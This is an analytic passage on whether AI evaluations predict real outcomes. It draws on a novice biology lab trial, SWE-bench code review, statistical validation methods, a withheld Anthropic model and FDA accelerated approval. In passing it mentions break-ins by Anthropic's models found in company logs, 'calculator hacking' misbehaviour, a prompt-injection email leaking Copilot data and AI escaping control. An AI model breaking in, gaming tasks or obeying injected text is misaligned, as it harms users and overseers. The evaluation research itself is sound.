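Usage records can't settle claims about what people can do with a model's help. Developers worry, for example, that AI might help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Leading models outperform experts on several written biology tests, including one on solving virology problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helped beginners in a laboratory.

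The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks and used them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

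The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

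In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without. They greatly overestimated how many people would finish, but the trial doesn't rule out the 2.25-fold increase they predicted from AI. Its interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

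The trial weakens the inference from a high benchmark score to a large benefit for beginners. It doesn't show that the scores were wrong, because the benchmarks had not predicted a completion rate. Expert-written questions supply technical terms that a beginner may not know, and an expert can spot a bad answer. In the trial, models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

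The result applies to models from mid-2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it. The tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models. A trial like this comes too late to inform the release of the models it tests, but it can help evaluators decide how much weight to give the next model's benchmark scores.

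### Code that passed its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, marks an AI's code as correct if it passes automated tests. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, can reject code for many reasons besides failing tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, Whitfill and colleagues (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 pieces of AI-written code. The maintainers didn't know whether the code they were reviewing was written by a person or an AI.

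The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. Whitfill and colleagues therefore expressed the AI results as a percentage of that baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

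For validation, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is stable. If maintainers always accepted half of the solutions that passed, an evaluator could halve the score and have a good forecast. But the gap seems to vary. GPT-5's code had more quality problems than the Anthropic models' code, and the automated tests didn't measure those problems. Acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this finding largely disappeared when the researchers looked only at models that had been the best of their time. Five models are too few to settle whether the gap is stable.

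The maintainers made hypothetical decisions without the automated checks they normally use. The AI agents had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments, so better prompting or a round of feedback might close much of the gap. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Kirgis and colleagues cite the study as evidence that benchmarks miss qualities that matter in use. That seems a fair reading, as long as nobody applies the 24-point figure to current models.

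### Outcomes that everyone tries to prevent

The highest-stakes evaluations are about catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Developers and governments try to prevent these outcomes, so the absence of a disaster can't show that a warning was wrong.

Evaluators therefore have to use precursors, which are earlier events on the path to the harm, and near misses, where something stopped the harm at a late stage. It helps to measure precursors before the safeguards act. For example, a developer can count how often a filter blocks dangerous instructions that the model produced, and compare that count with the pre-release test even if the filter never fails. The count misses any request that neither the filter nor a later review recognises as dangerous.

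The laboratory trial shows how precursors can be both useful and misleading. Only nine people completed the core tasks, far too few for a precise comparison. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. These steps may point to a real benefit that the main result misses and that could matter with more time or a better model. But a reader who saw only the smaller steps might conclude that AI helped novices complete the work, which the main result doesn't show.

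Waymo's data allow a rough check of a precursor against a more severe outcome. If serious crashes had fallen in proportion to all injury crashes, Waymo would have had about 10 of them instead of three. A prediction based on injury crashes would have been right that serious crashes would fall, but would have underestimated by how much. People can measure that error in driving because serious crashes happen. No such check exists for an AI catastrophe, and a prediction based on precursors could underestimate the risk.

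Near misses are also hard to find in public records. Kumar and colleagues distinguish real harm from a demonstration that harm was possible, such as the discovery that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Only five of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations or reported security flaws involved real harm. These records show what can go wrong, but their number depends on how many researchers are looking. Near misses in ordinary use would be better evidence, but only 23 of the registry's 202 records of attacks or failures outside such research ended without real harm. Near misses are probably much more common than that but don't become public. The break-ins by Anthropic's models, for instance, were discovered only because the company searched its own logs.

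A more workable approach is to test each step in the path to a catastrophe separately. For biological weapons, one study could measure whether models give novices correct instructions, another whether the novices can follow them, and a third how often people ask for such help in real use. Researchers can compare test scores with each of these outcomes. They can't ethically test the final step, from a capable person with bad intentions to an actual attack, so any estimate of the overall risk will depend partly on judgement.

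## Estimating whether the evaluations predicted the outcomes

An analyst can put matched test results and outcomes in one table and check whether the tests predicted the outcomes. The table below has invented numbers for eight models. The score is the share of risky test requests that a model answered, and the outcome is a harmful reply that reaches a user. Both rates are per million uses.

| Model | Score | Predicted rate | Decision | Added safeguards | Exposure (million uses) | Harmful replies | Observed rate |
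|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4 | Release | None | 10 | 70 | 7 |
| B | 3% | 6 | Release | None | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| C | 5% | 10 | Release | None | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| D | 6% | 12 | Release | None | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| E | 8% | 16 | Release | None | 10 | 120 | 12 |
| F | 12% | 24 | Release | None | 5 | 90 | 18 |
| G | 25% | 50 | Release | Filter on replies | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| H | 30% | 60 | Withhold | n/a | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

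The score and the prediction need separate columns because converting the score into a prediction can introduce errors. Here, the conversion assumes two harmful replies per million uses for each percentage point. Yu and colleagues calculate exposure by combining refusal rates with how common each kind of request is. They report an exposure of 1.15% for violence and extremism, but their formula and inputs give about 0.15%. Readers can find the discrepancy only because the paper includes the inputs.

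### Correlation and calibration

Models A to F went out without added safeguards, so they are the simplest to analyse. The validity correlation measures how closely the outcome follows the score:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a model's score, y is its observed rate, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, 6 and 12. The formula gives 79/√(66 × 178), or 0.73. A value of 1 would mean all six models fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

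Someone choosing between models may care only about their order. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging rankings of AI agents by how well the order in the test matches the order outside it. For the six models, the correlation between the two orders is 0.77. The paper also discusses an easier check, which holds back part of the same benchmark and uses it in place of outside results. Failing this check counts strongly against a ranking, but passing it is little evidence that the ranking holds outside the benchmark.

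A calibration check tests whether the predicted rates were the right size. A correlation can't, because r would still be 0.73 if every prediction had been ten times too low. Multiplying each model's predicted rate by its exposure and adding the results gives 600 expected harmful replies for the six models. The observed number is 580, so the ratio of observed to expected is 0.97.

That looks excellent, but model A had 70 harmful replies where the prediction implied 40, and model F had 90 where it implied 120. A line fitted to the six pairs of rates is

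observed rate = 4.8 + 0.60 × predicted rate

Perfect predictions would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope of 0.60 means the predictions were too extreme, generally too low for the safer models and too high for the riskier ones.

Medical researchers face the same problem. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* tested a formula that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. The ratio of observed to expected births was 1.01, but the calibration slope was 0.74, so the formula's estimates were too low for some couples and too high for others. *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest* warns that an overall ratio can hide large errors in particular risk groups.

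In the GPT-5.4 forecasts by Williams and colleagues, the forecast rates for the 20 categories add up to 1,222 per 100,000 replies, and the real rates add up to 1,444. The ratio of the totals, 1.18, doesn't show that the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. On a logarithmic scale, the slope is about 0.80.

### Too few models and too few events

The six models in the table are far too few to trust a correlation of 0.73, because its 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.97. To get this interval, statisticians usually transform r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. They then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert back. With 12 models and r = 0.5, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.33, which gives an interval from −0.10 to 0.83. The test's results might therefore track outcomes closely or have a slight negative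 correlation with them.

With a hundred models and r = 0.5, the interval would narrow to between 0.34 and 0.63. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats related models as independent.

One remedy is to split each model's outcomes by type of behaviour or use, which gives more rows but changes what the correlation means. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) used conversations in which people rated their satisfaction with 21 language models. Another model read each conversation and predicted the rating. Its predictions correlated with individual ratings at 0.40, but the correlation rose to 0.93 when both were averaged within 63 groups, one for each combination of model and conversation type. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings. A published validity correlation is therefore hard to interpret without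 a statement of what each row represents.

Extra rows also share causes of error. The 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 study all depended on the same simulation software, so they aren't 20 independent tests of the method.

Rare outcomes cause a different difficulty, because showing that a rate is very low takes many uses. Suppose a model has no harmful events in 300 independent uses. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The data are therefore compatible with a rate of almost one in a hundred. In general, seeing no events in n independent uses puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n, so showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million uses with no events. Three hundred messages from ten people would provide less evidence than 300 independent uses, because one person's messages tend to resemble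 each other.

The limit also assumes that someone would notice a single event. Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, the chance of each kind appearing fewer than ten times could be at most 0.5%. A kind meets that condition if it is expected to appear at least 20 times in their 700,000 replies, which gives a limit of 29 per million. The simple rule would have given about 4 per million.

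More exposure is the best way to improve estimates of rare events, but pooling similar models or counting a more common precursor also helps. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing* suggests that smoothing, which adjusts a noisy estimate for one group using information from related groups, may be especially useful when outcomes are rare. But smoothing can hide a model that really is unusual, so an archive should also keep the raw counts.

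### Models that nobody released

Model H has a prediction but no outcome, because its developer withheld the model. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court can learn whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so a risk score lacks outcomes for the people judges considered most dangerous. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decisions it is supposed to improve.

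Leaving out the withheld models usually makes a good test look worse. Employment psychologists know this as range restriction. An employer who hires only high scorers sees job performance for people with similar scores, and small differences in score are easily drowned out by everything else that affects performance. The standard correction is

r_c = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the released models, u is the standard deviation of scores among all tested models divided by that among the released ones, and r_c is the estimated correlation for all of them. If r is 0.30 and u is 2, the corrected value is 0.53.

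The formula follows from a short calculation. If scores and outcomes among the released models are measured in units of their standard deviations, the line relating them has a slope of 0.30, and the scores explain 0.09 of the outcomes' variance, leaving 0.91 unexplained. If the spread of the scores doubles while the slope and the unexplained variance stay the same, the explained variance becomes (0.30 × 2)² = 0.36, the total variance becomes 0.36 + 0.91 = 1.27, and the correlation becomes 0.60/√1.27 = 0.53.

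Keeping everything else the same is a strong assumption. It requires the straight line to continue into the range where nobody has outcomes, the scatter around the line to stay the same size, and the decision to depend on the score alone. If a developer withholds a model partly because staff saw it do something alarming, the high-scoring models the developer releases will be safer than their scores imply, and the formula will give the wrong answer.

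In the table, the scores of all eight models are 2.9 times as spread out as those of A to F, so the formula raises r from 0.73 to 0.95. This correction is risky because it extends the line to a score of 30%, although no model released without a filter scored above 12%. The corrected estimate can also be imprecise, because the correction adds no information. With 12 released models, r = 0.30 and u = 2, the corrected interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.91.

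*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) notes that direct selection on the score distorts correlations but not regression slopes. Analysts with the raw data can therefore report the slope from the calibration check, which needs no correction if the relationship between score and outcome is linear and models were selected for release on the score alone.

Calculating u requires the scores of withheld models, so the archive must keep them. Guessing u from the share of models withheld tends to exaggerate it. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes SAT scores at 174 American colleges. On average, the colleges admitted 62% of applicants, which would imply a u of 1.54 if they had selected on SAT scores alone. The actual u was 1.2, presumably because colleges also consider other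 things. Developers, too, consider more than one test when they decide on a release.

Other remedies make different assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses the observed cases to estimate outcomes for the unobserved ones, and acknowledges that performance across all cases can't be determined without some such assumption. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail here. For example, giving more weight to released cases that resemble the withheld ones is impossible if the developer withheld every case of that kind.

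*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes their alternative, which relies on agreement between experts. If several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case, the analyst assumes that the outcome would have been bad. That may be reasonable for training a model to make similar decisions, but it is a poor way to validate a dangerous-capability test. The experts probably relied on that test or a similar one, so the analyst would be assuming what the validation is meant to establish.

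If one developer releases a model that another would have withheld, its outcomes help analysts estimate what withheld models would have done, provided the two developers' models and users are similar. Analysts can also report bounds instead of a single estimate, which avoids guessing about the withheld models. Suppose a test flags five models, developers withhold three of them, and one of the two released causes the predicted harm. Between one and four of the five flags were right, a wide range of 20% to 80%.

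### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made such a decision on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that general access could speed up attacks, so it offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets its rules for managing severe risks, did not require it to limit access in this way.

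The implied prediction was that general release would have led to more attacks. Nobody can check this directly, because Mythos Preview was not generally released. The same problem applies to the same document's reassuring prediction that the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even with general access.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners in the restricted release had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This is evidence for one step in the argument, from finding flaws in a test to finding them in real software. But the count has no denominator, such as the amount of code searched, and no comparison with what another model would have found in the same code. It also comes from defenders, so it can't show how many attackers would have used the model or how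 often they would have succeeded.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic hasn't released the details needed to check its data. He also notes that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, but this doesn't by itself count against the model, since finding flaws can easily outpace repairing them. His complaint about the missing details is harder to answer, though an archive with records for each vulnerability would partly address it.

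On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class available to the general public, according to Nolan (2026). The outcomes of that release don't fill the gap left by Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 is a newer model and Anthropic released it with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. A low rate of cyberattacks with Fable 5 could mean that the original warning was exaggerated, or that the classifiers worked. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 for a time, so an analyst would need the dates of the suspension to calculate the exposure.

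### When a warning prevents the harm

Model G in the table shows what happens when a developer acts on a correct prediction. The test predicted 50 harmful replies per million uses, which we assume was exactly right for the model before any changes. The developer then added a filter, and the rate fell to 5. Model C, which the test didn't flag, stayed at 10. Someone who compares only the outcomes will conclude that the test ranked the two models in the wrong order. Adding G to the analysis of A to F lowers the correlation from 0.73 to −0.12.

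*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that anyone evaluating a prediction sees the outcome under only one of the possible decisions. It mentions models that identify students who would fail without tutoring. If the school tutors those students and they pass, the prediction may still have been right. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* examines how treatment can lower the rate of the predicted outcome and so distort a model's measured accuracy.

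Decisions can also make a bad prediction look good. The cardiac arrest review lists self-fulfilling prophecy as a general limitation of such research, since recording a poor prognosis may itself affect what happens to a patient. Something similar could happen if a developer monitored an AI model less closely because a test suggested it was safe. The developer would record fewer incidents, and the test would appear to be right. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies predictions that change outcomes together with missing outcomes. This combination is relevant to AI releases because a single test result can lead a developer to change what happens or to leave some outcomes unrecorded.

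The easiest remedy is to record the safeguards and count both the replies they block and the replies that get through. For model G, the 45 blocked replies per million and the 5 that got through add up to the predicted 50. The evaluator should also state two predictions in advance, one with the filter and one without.

This works less well when the safeguard acts earlier. Fable 5's classifiers stop the main model from responding, so there is no harmful reply to count. Anthropic could run a sample of the blocked requests through the unprotected model in isolation and grade the results. It would have to do so within 30 days, after which it deletes almost all traffic on these models. The sample would still miss requests that attackers never sent because the safeguards led them to give up or go elsewhere.

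A staged rollout can measure a safeguard's effect directly if the developer assigns the safeguard at random. With one million uses of model G without the filter and one million with it, the expected numbers of harmful replies are 50 and 5, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Leaving the filter off also exposes users to about 45 more harmful replies, which might be acceptable for a mild harm, such as needlessly rude answers, but not for help with cyberattacks. Releasing a model first to trusted partners is safer and gives early warning of some problems, but access isn't assigned at random. The vetted defenders who use Mythos 5 (the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted) differ from the public in many ways besides their safeguards.

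When a developer applies a fixed threshold, analysts can compare cases just above and below it. Suppose the developer adds a filter whenever a model's predicted rate exceeds 20 harmful replies per million. If models with a predicted rate of 19 have an average observed rate of 18, and those with a predicted rate of 21 have an average observed rate of 2, the filter removes roughly 90% of harmful replies. Dividing model G's observed rate of 5 by the remaining 10% gives its original rate of 50, as long as the filter works as well on risky models as on borderline ones. Finding enough models near the threshold is difficult, especially if developers adjust a model until it falls just below. The method seems more promising for individual requests. A classifier like Fable 5's intervenes in under 5% of sessions, but a popular product has so many sessions that thousands could fall close to the threshold.

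None of this is acceptable or practical for the worst harms, so evaluators have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished laboratory results from a company that develops gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. The company already had these results, so the criterion was independent and nobody had to make anything dangerous. But shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, and success at it may not carry over to harder ones. Harmless tasks share this weakness with any surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters.

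Recording the safeguards should come first because the other comparisons depend on it. Randomised rollouts give the clearest evidence for mild and reversible harms, and harmless proxies may be the only option for severe ones. A threshold comparison is worth doing when a threshold rule already exists, but it estimates the safeguard's effect and gives no direct evidence on whether the test ranks models correctly far from the threshold.

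### What carries over to the next generation

By the time an analyst has outcomes for a dozen models, developers may have replaced most of those models and evaluators may have replaced the tests. A finding that one version of a test predicted one model's behaviour is then mostly of historical interest, but more general findings can stay useful for longer.

A forecasting method's accuracy can be estimated from its past errors. In the GPT-5.4 study, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate and 19 were within a factor of four. If those errors are typical, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 for the next model gives the real rate about a 75% chance of being between 5 and 20, and about a 95% chance of being between 2.5 and 40. These figures are only a starting point, because they come from a single release and OpenAI has since changed the software. Data from each later release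 would improve them, even though the models and categories change.

Relations between test scores can also persist from older models to newer ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used older models' results to predict new models' scores on benchmarks they hadn't yet been tested on. For DeepSeek-R1, using data from 23 older models, the median error was 22.9% when the researchers knew one of its scores and 5.1% when they knew ten. This method could save an evaluator time before a deadline. But it only predicts test scores from other test scores, so it can't show that any of the tests predicts behaviour in use.

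The most useful validation evidence to carry over from one generation of models to the next may be evidence about a type of inference. For example, analysts might infer behaviour in real conversations from behaviour in replayed ones, or success in a laboratory from answers to written biology questions. If each generation provides a small study of the same inference, analysts can pool the studies.

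Employment testing offers a precedent. Psychologists used to believe that a test's validity depended on the workplace, because studies of the same kind of test gave very different results. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation was chance. For example, if the true correlation between test scores and job performance were 0.30 everywhere and each study had 50 workers, sampling error alone would spread most of the results between about 0.02 and 0.53. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *2007-2008 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award*, which honours Schmidt, their findings led the field to abandon its earlier belief.

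Their method averages the correlations, giving larger studies more weight, and then estimates how much the correlations would vary by chance. In the example, the expected standard deviation is about (1 − 0.30²)/√49, or 0.13. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.15, subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of √(0.15² − 0.13²), or about 0.07, for real variation between workplaces. The analyst then corrects the average for range restriction and for unreliable ratings of job performance.

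If ten groups of 12 AI models had a common correlation of 0.5 between evaluation scores and outcomes, pooling them would give an interval of 0.33 to 0.64 for that correlation, compared with −0.10 to 0.83 for one group alone. The groups would need the same kind of outcome and records of their safeguards. Pooling the slopes would also require scores on a common scale.

Researchers later disagreed about the corrections. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that this and many similar estimates were too high, because researchers had taken correction factors from one kind of study and applied them to another. Some studies test applicants and follow those who get the job. If the employer selects directly on the test, the scores of those hired span a much narrower range than the applicants' scores. But around 80%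 of studies test current employees, most of whom got their jobs in some other way. Their scores are nearly as spread out as the applicants', so they need little correction.

A European review included 120 studies but had estimates of u for only 20, with an average of 1.61. It applied that average to all the studies, even though 78% of them were of current employees. Together with a correction for unreliable performance ratings, this raised the estimated validity of ability tests from 0.29 to 0.62.

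*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a revised estimate of 0.31 for ability tests, and its table lists a newer one of 0.23. The estimate for structured interviews fell only from 0.51 to 0.42, and they moved to the top of the list. Nobody in this dispute rejects the correction formula. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction when there is no sound basis for one, because a small underestimate is better than a large overestimate.

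Oh and colleagues reply that making no correction means assuming that u is 1, and they see no compelling evidence for that. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national data on people who take such tests, adjusted downwards because the people who apply for a given job vary less. They also warn that the range can shrink greatly if the employer's earlier selection method resembles the new test.

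That warning probably matters more for AI than for hiring. If a developer releases only the half of its models that score as safer on one test, the released models' scores on a second test that has a correlation of 0.5 with the first keep about 92% of their spread, and a correction would hardly matter. At a correlation of 0.9, they keep only about 69%. Tests of closely related dangerous capabilities could well correlate that strongly. Evaluators have an advantage over employers because they can keep the score of every model they test, including the withheld ones, and calculate u instead of guessing it.

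The precedent is also weaker because job applicants in 1990 were much like those in 1960, whereas a new AI model may have tools its predecessors lacked or may recognise tests that they didn't. An analyst can check whether the older evidence still applies by using older generations to predict the newest generation's outcomes, and adding the newest generation to the pool only after comparing the predictions with what happened. If the errors are much larger than before, the old evidence no longer applies to the new models, and the evaluator should widen the intervals on the next forecast.

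## How drug regulators approve early and confirm later

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a procedure, called accelerated approval, for approving drugs on early evidence before their benefit is confirmed. It covers drugs that treat serious conditions and seem to offer an advantage over existing treatments. The company can show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, such as the size of a tumour, rather than that patients live longer or feel better. The FDA must judge that this effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. After approval, the company must generally run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. If that trial fails, the FDA can use a faster procedure than usual to withdraw the drug.

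A decision-driven evaluation of an AI model resembles the first half of this procedure. Usually nobody has to carry out the second half.

### Makena, from approval to withdrawal

Doctors gave Makena, a weekly hormone injection, to pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The intended benefit was healthier newborns, but the main evidence for approval was a count of early births. The FDA's 2022 briefing describes the original trial, which ran from 1999 to 2002 and included 463 women. Of those on Makena, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on a placebo.

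When Makena's maker applied for approval in 2006, an advisory panel voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate for death or illness in newborns. The panel voted 20 to 1 to accept birth before 32 weeks, but the trial's results for those births were statistically weaker. The FDA changed its mind about the 37-week measure after new research showed that babies born only a few weeks early have more problems than full-term babies. It approved the drug in February 2011 on condition that the maker complete a second trial.

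The new research compared babies born at different times, so it couldn't show that a drug that delays birth makes the baby healthier. The FDA's briefing raises the possibility that early labour is sometimes a response to harmful conditions in the womb, in which case delaying birth could make things worse.

The second trial began in 2009, finished in 2018 and included 1,708 women.

| Outcome | First trial, Makena | First trial, placebo | Second trial, Makena | Second trial, placebo |
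|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Newborn death or serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

In the first trial, the difference in newborn complications was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned to use it as a measure of success. In the second trial, Makena made no apparent difference to any of the four outcomes.

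In Makena's second trial, the drug didn't delay births, so the trial couldn't test whether delaying births helps newborns. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate failed, though people often cite Makena as an example of a failed surrogate. The first trial's finding that the drug reduced early births was probably wrong, or at least peculiar to that trial. Its designers had expected 37% of untreated women to give birth early, and 37% of treated women did. The placebo group's 55% rate was unusual, and both the FDA and its advisory panel had questioned it in 2006.

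The second trial's results are also more conclusive for early births than for newborns' health. The 95% interval for births before 37 weeks runs from a 12% reduction to a 28% increase, which rules out the 32% reduction found in the first trial. For newborn complications, the interval runs from a 32% reduction to a 61% increase, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

An AI evaluation can fail in either of these ways. A model's score may not hold up on a new set of similar items, or it may hold up but still not predict what happens in use. A follow-up study should repeat the test as well as measure the outcome, because the outcome alone can't show which failure occurred.

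### How the approval obstructed its own check

Once American women could get Makena from a doctor, few wanted to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Only 391 of the women in the second trial were American, and most of them had joined before the approval. 61% of the participants were from Russia and Ukraine.

This gave the drug's owner, Covis, an argument for keeping it on sale. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, describes the three-day hearing in October 2022. Covis argued that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk than those in the first, and that the later result didn't cancel the earlier one. The FDA's drug centre replied that it had looked at higher-risk groups in both trials and found no consistent benefit. The advisory panel voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not confirmed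 a benefit to newborns. Thirteen members voted that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena prevented early births, one voted that it did, and one abstained.

Covis also offered to run another trial. The FDA's drug centre estimated that the trial would take about ten years and said it would be infeasible in the United States while the drug was on sale. On 6 April 2023, the FDA ordered Makena off the market (Fortune, 2023) and withdrew the generic versions at the same time. Makena had been on sale for 12 years, the last four of them after the maker announced the failed trial.

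AI evaluators will face the same difficulty after a general release, because a comparison group without access to the model will be hard to find. Hong and colleagues' laboratory study avoided this by limiting half its novices to the internet, but that gets harder as people rely more on AI for ordinary work. A developer that wants a clean comparison should probably begin it before the release, or while only some users have access.

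### How often the benefit appeared

In a 2024 JAMA paper, Ian Liu and colleagues studied 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 (summarised in American Association for Cancer Research, *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit*, 2024). After a median of 6.3 years, 43% of the drugs had shown a clinical benefit, judged by survival and quality of life, in confirmatory trials. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% were off the market, and trials of the other 15% were still going on.

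Of the 46 drugs, 20 had a demonstrated benefit. In all, 29 were converted to regular approval, 10 were withdrawn and 7 were undecided, so at least nine drugs got regular approval without a demonstrated improvement in survival or quality of life. The 43% is a little harsh because it counts the seven undecided drugs as failures. Without them, the figure is 20 out of 39, or about half.

The gap between 43% and 63% arises because the FDA accepts other evidence as confirmation. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions of drugs first approved between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 40% were based on longer survival, 44% on progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies), and most of the rest on tumour shrinkage. One drug was converted despite a negative trial. So in many cases the regulator checked one surrogate against another. *Factors in Time to Full Approval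 or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* points out that progression-free survival often doesn't track overall survival reliably. AI researchers do much the same when they validate a benchmark by comparing it with other benchmarks.

Early approval can still be justified, because patients may die waiting for a confirmatory trial. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 178,708 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, received cancer drugs early through accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 45% of these patients got a drug that lengthens survival for their kind of cancer, while 17% got one for a use that the FDA or the maker later withdrew. Patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of about $263,000 per year gained.

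Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of those years. (The total is a modeled estimate and may be somewhat too high, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assigned it to one with a survival benefit.) A success rate that gives every approval equal weight is therefore a poor measure of how much good or harm the approvals did. The same would be true for an archive of AI evaluations, because a test could be right about nine obscure models and wrong about one that a billion people use.

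### What Congress changed in 2022

Confirmatory trials often started late. According to MPR News' *FDA has new leverage over companies looking for a quicker drug approval* (2023), an investigation by the broadcaster NPR found that 42% of outstanding confirmatory studies had taken more than a year to begin or hadn't begun. At the time, the FDA could ask a company to start earlier, but no rule required the company to do so.

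In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The U.S. Code now also requires the agency to set the trial's conditions, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day of approval. The company must report its progress at least every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the reports in a searchable form. A company that doesn't pursue the trial diligently can lose the approval. The 2022 law didn't apply to Makena, because the FDA had already proposed withdrawing it.

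"Under way" needs a definition, or a company could satisfy the rule by enrolling one patient. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance, says that enrolment should have begun and that the completion date should be realistic and supported by the company's progress and plans. If approval is likely to drive participants away, the agency may require full enrolment before approval, which would have prevented much of the trouble with Makena's second trial. The draft allows exceptions, such as for some very rare diseases or for trials that have to wait for an outbreak.

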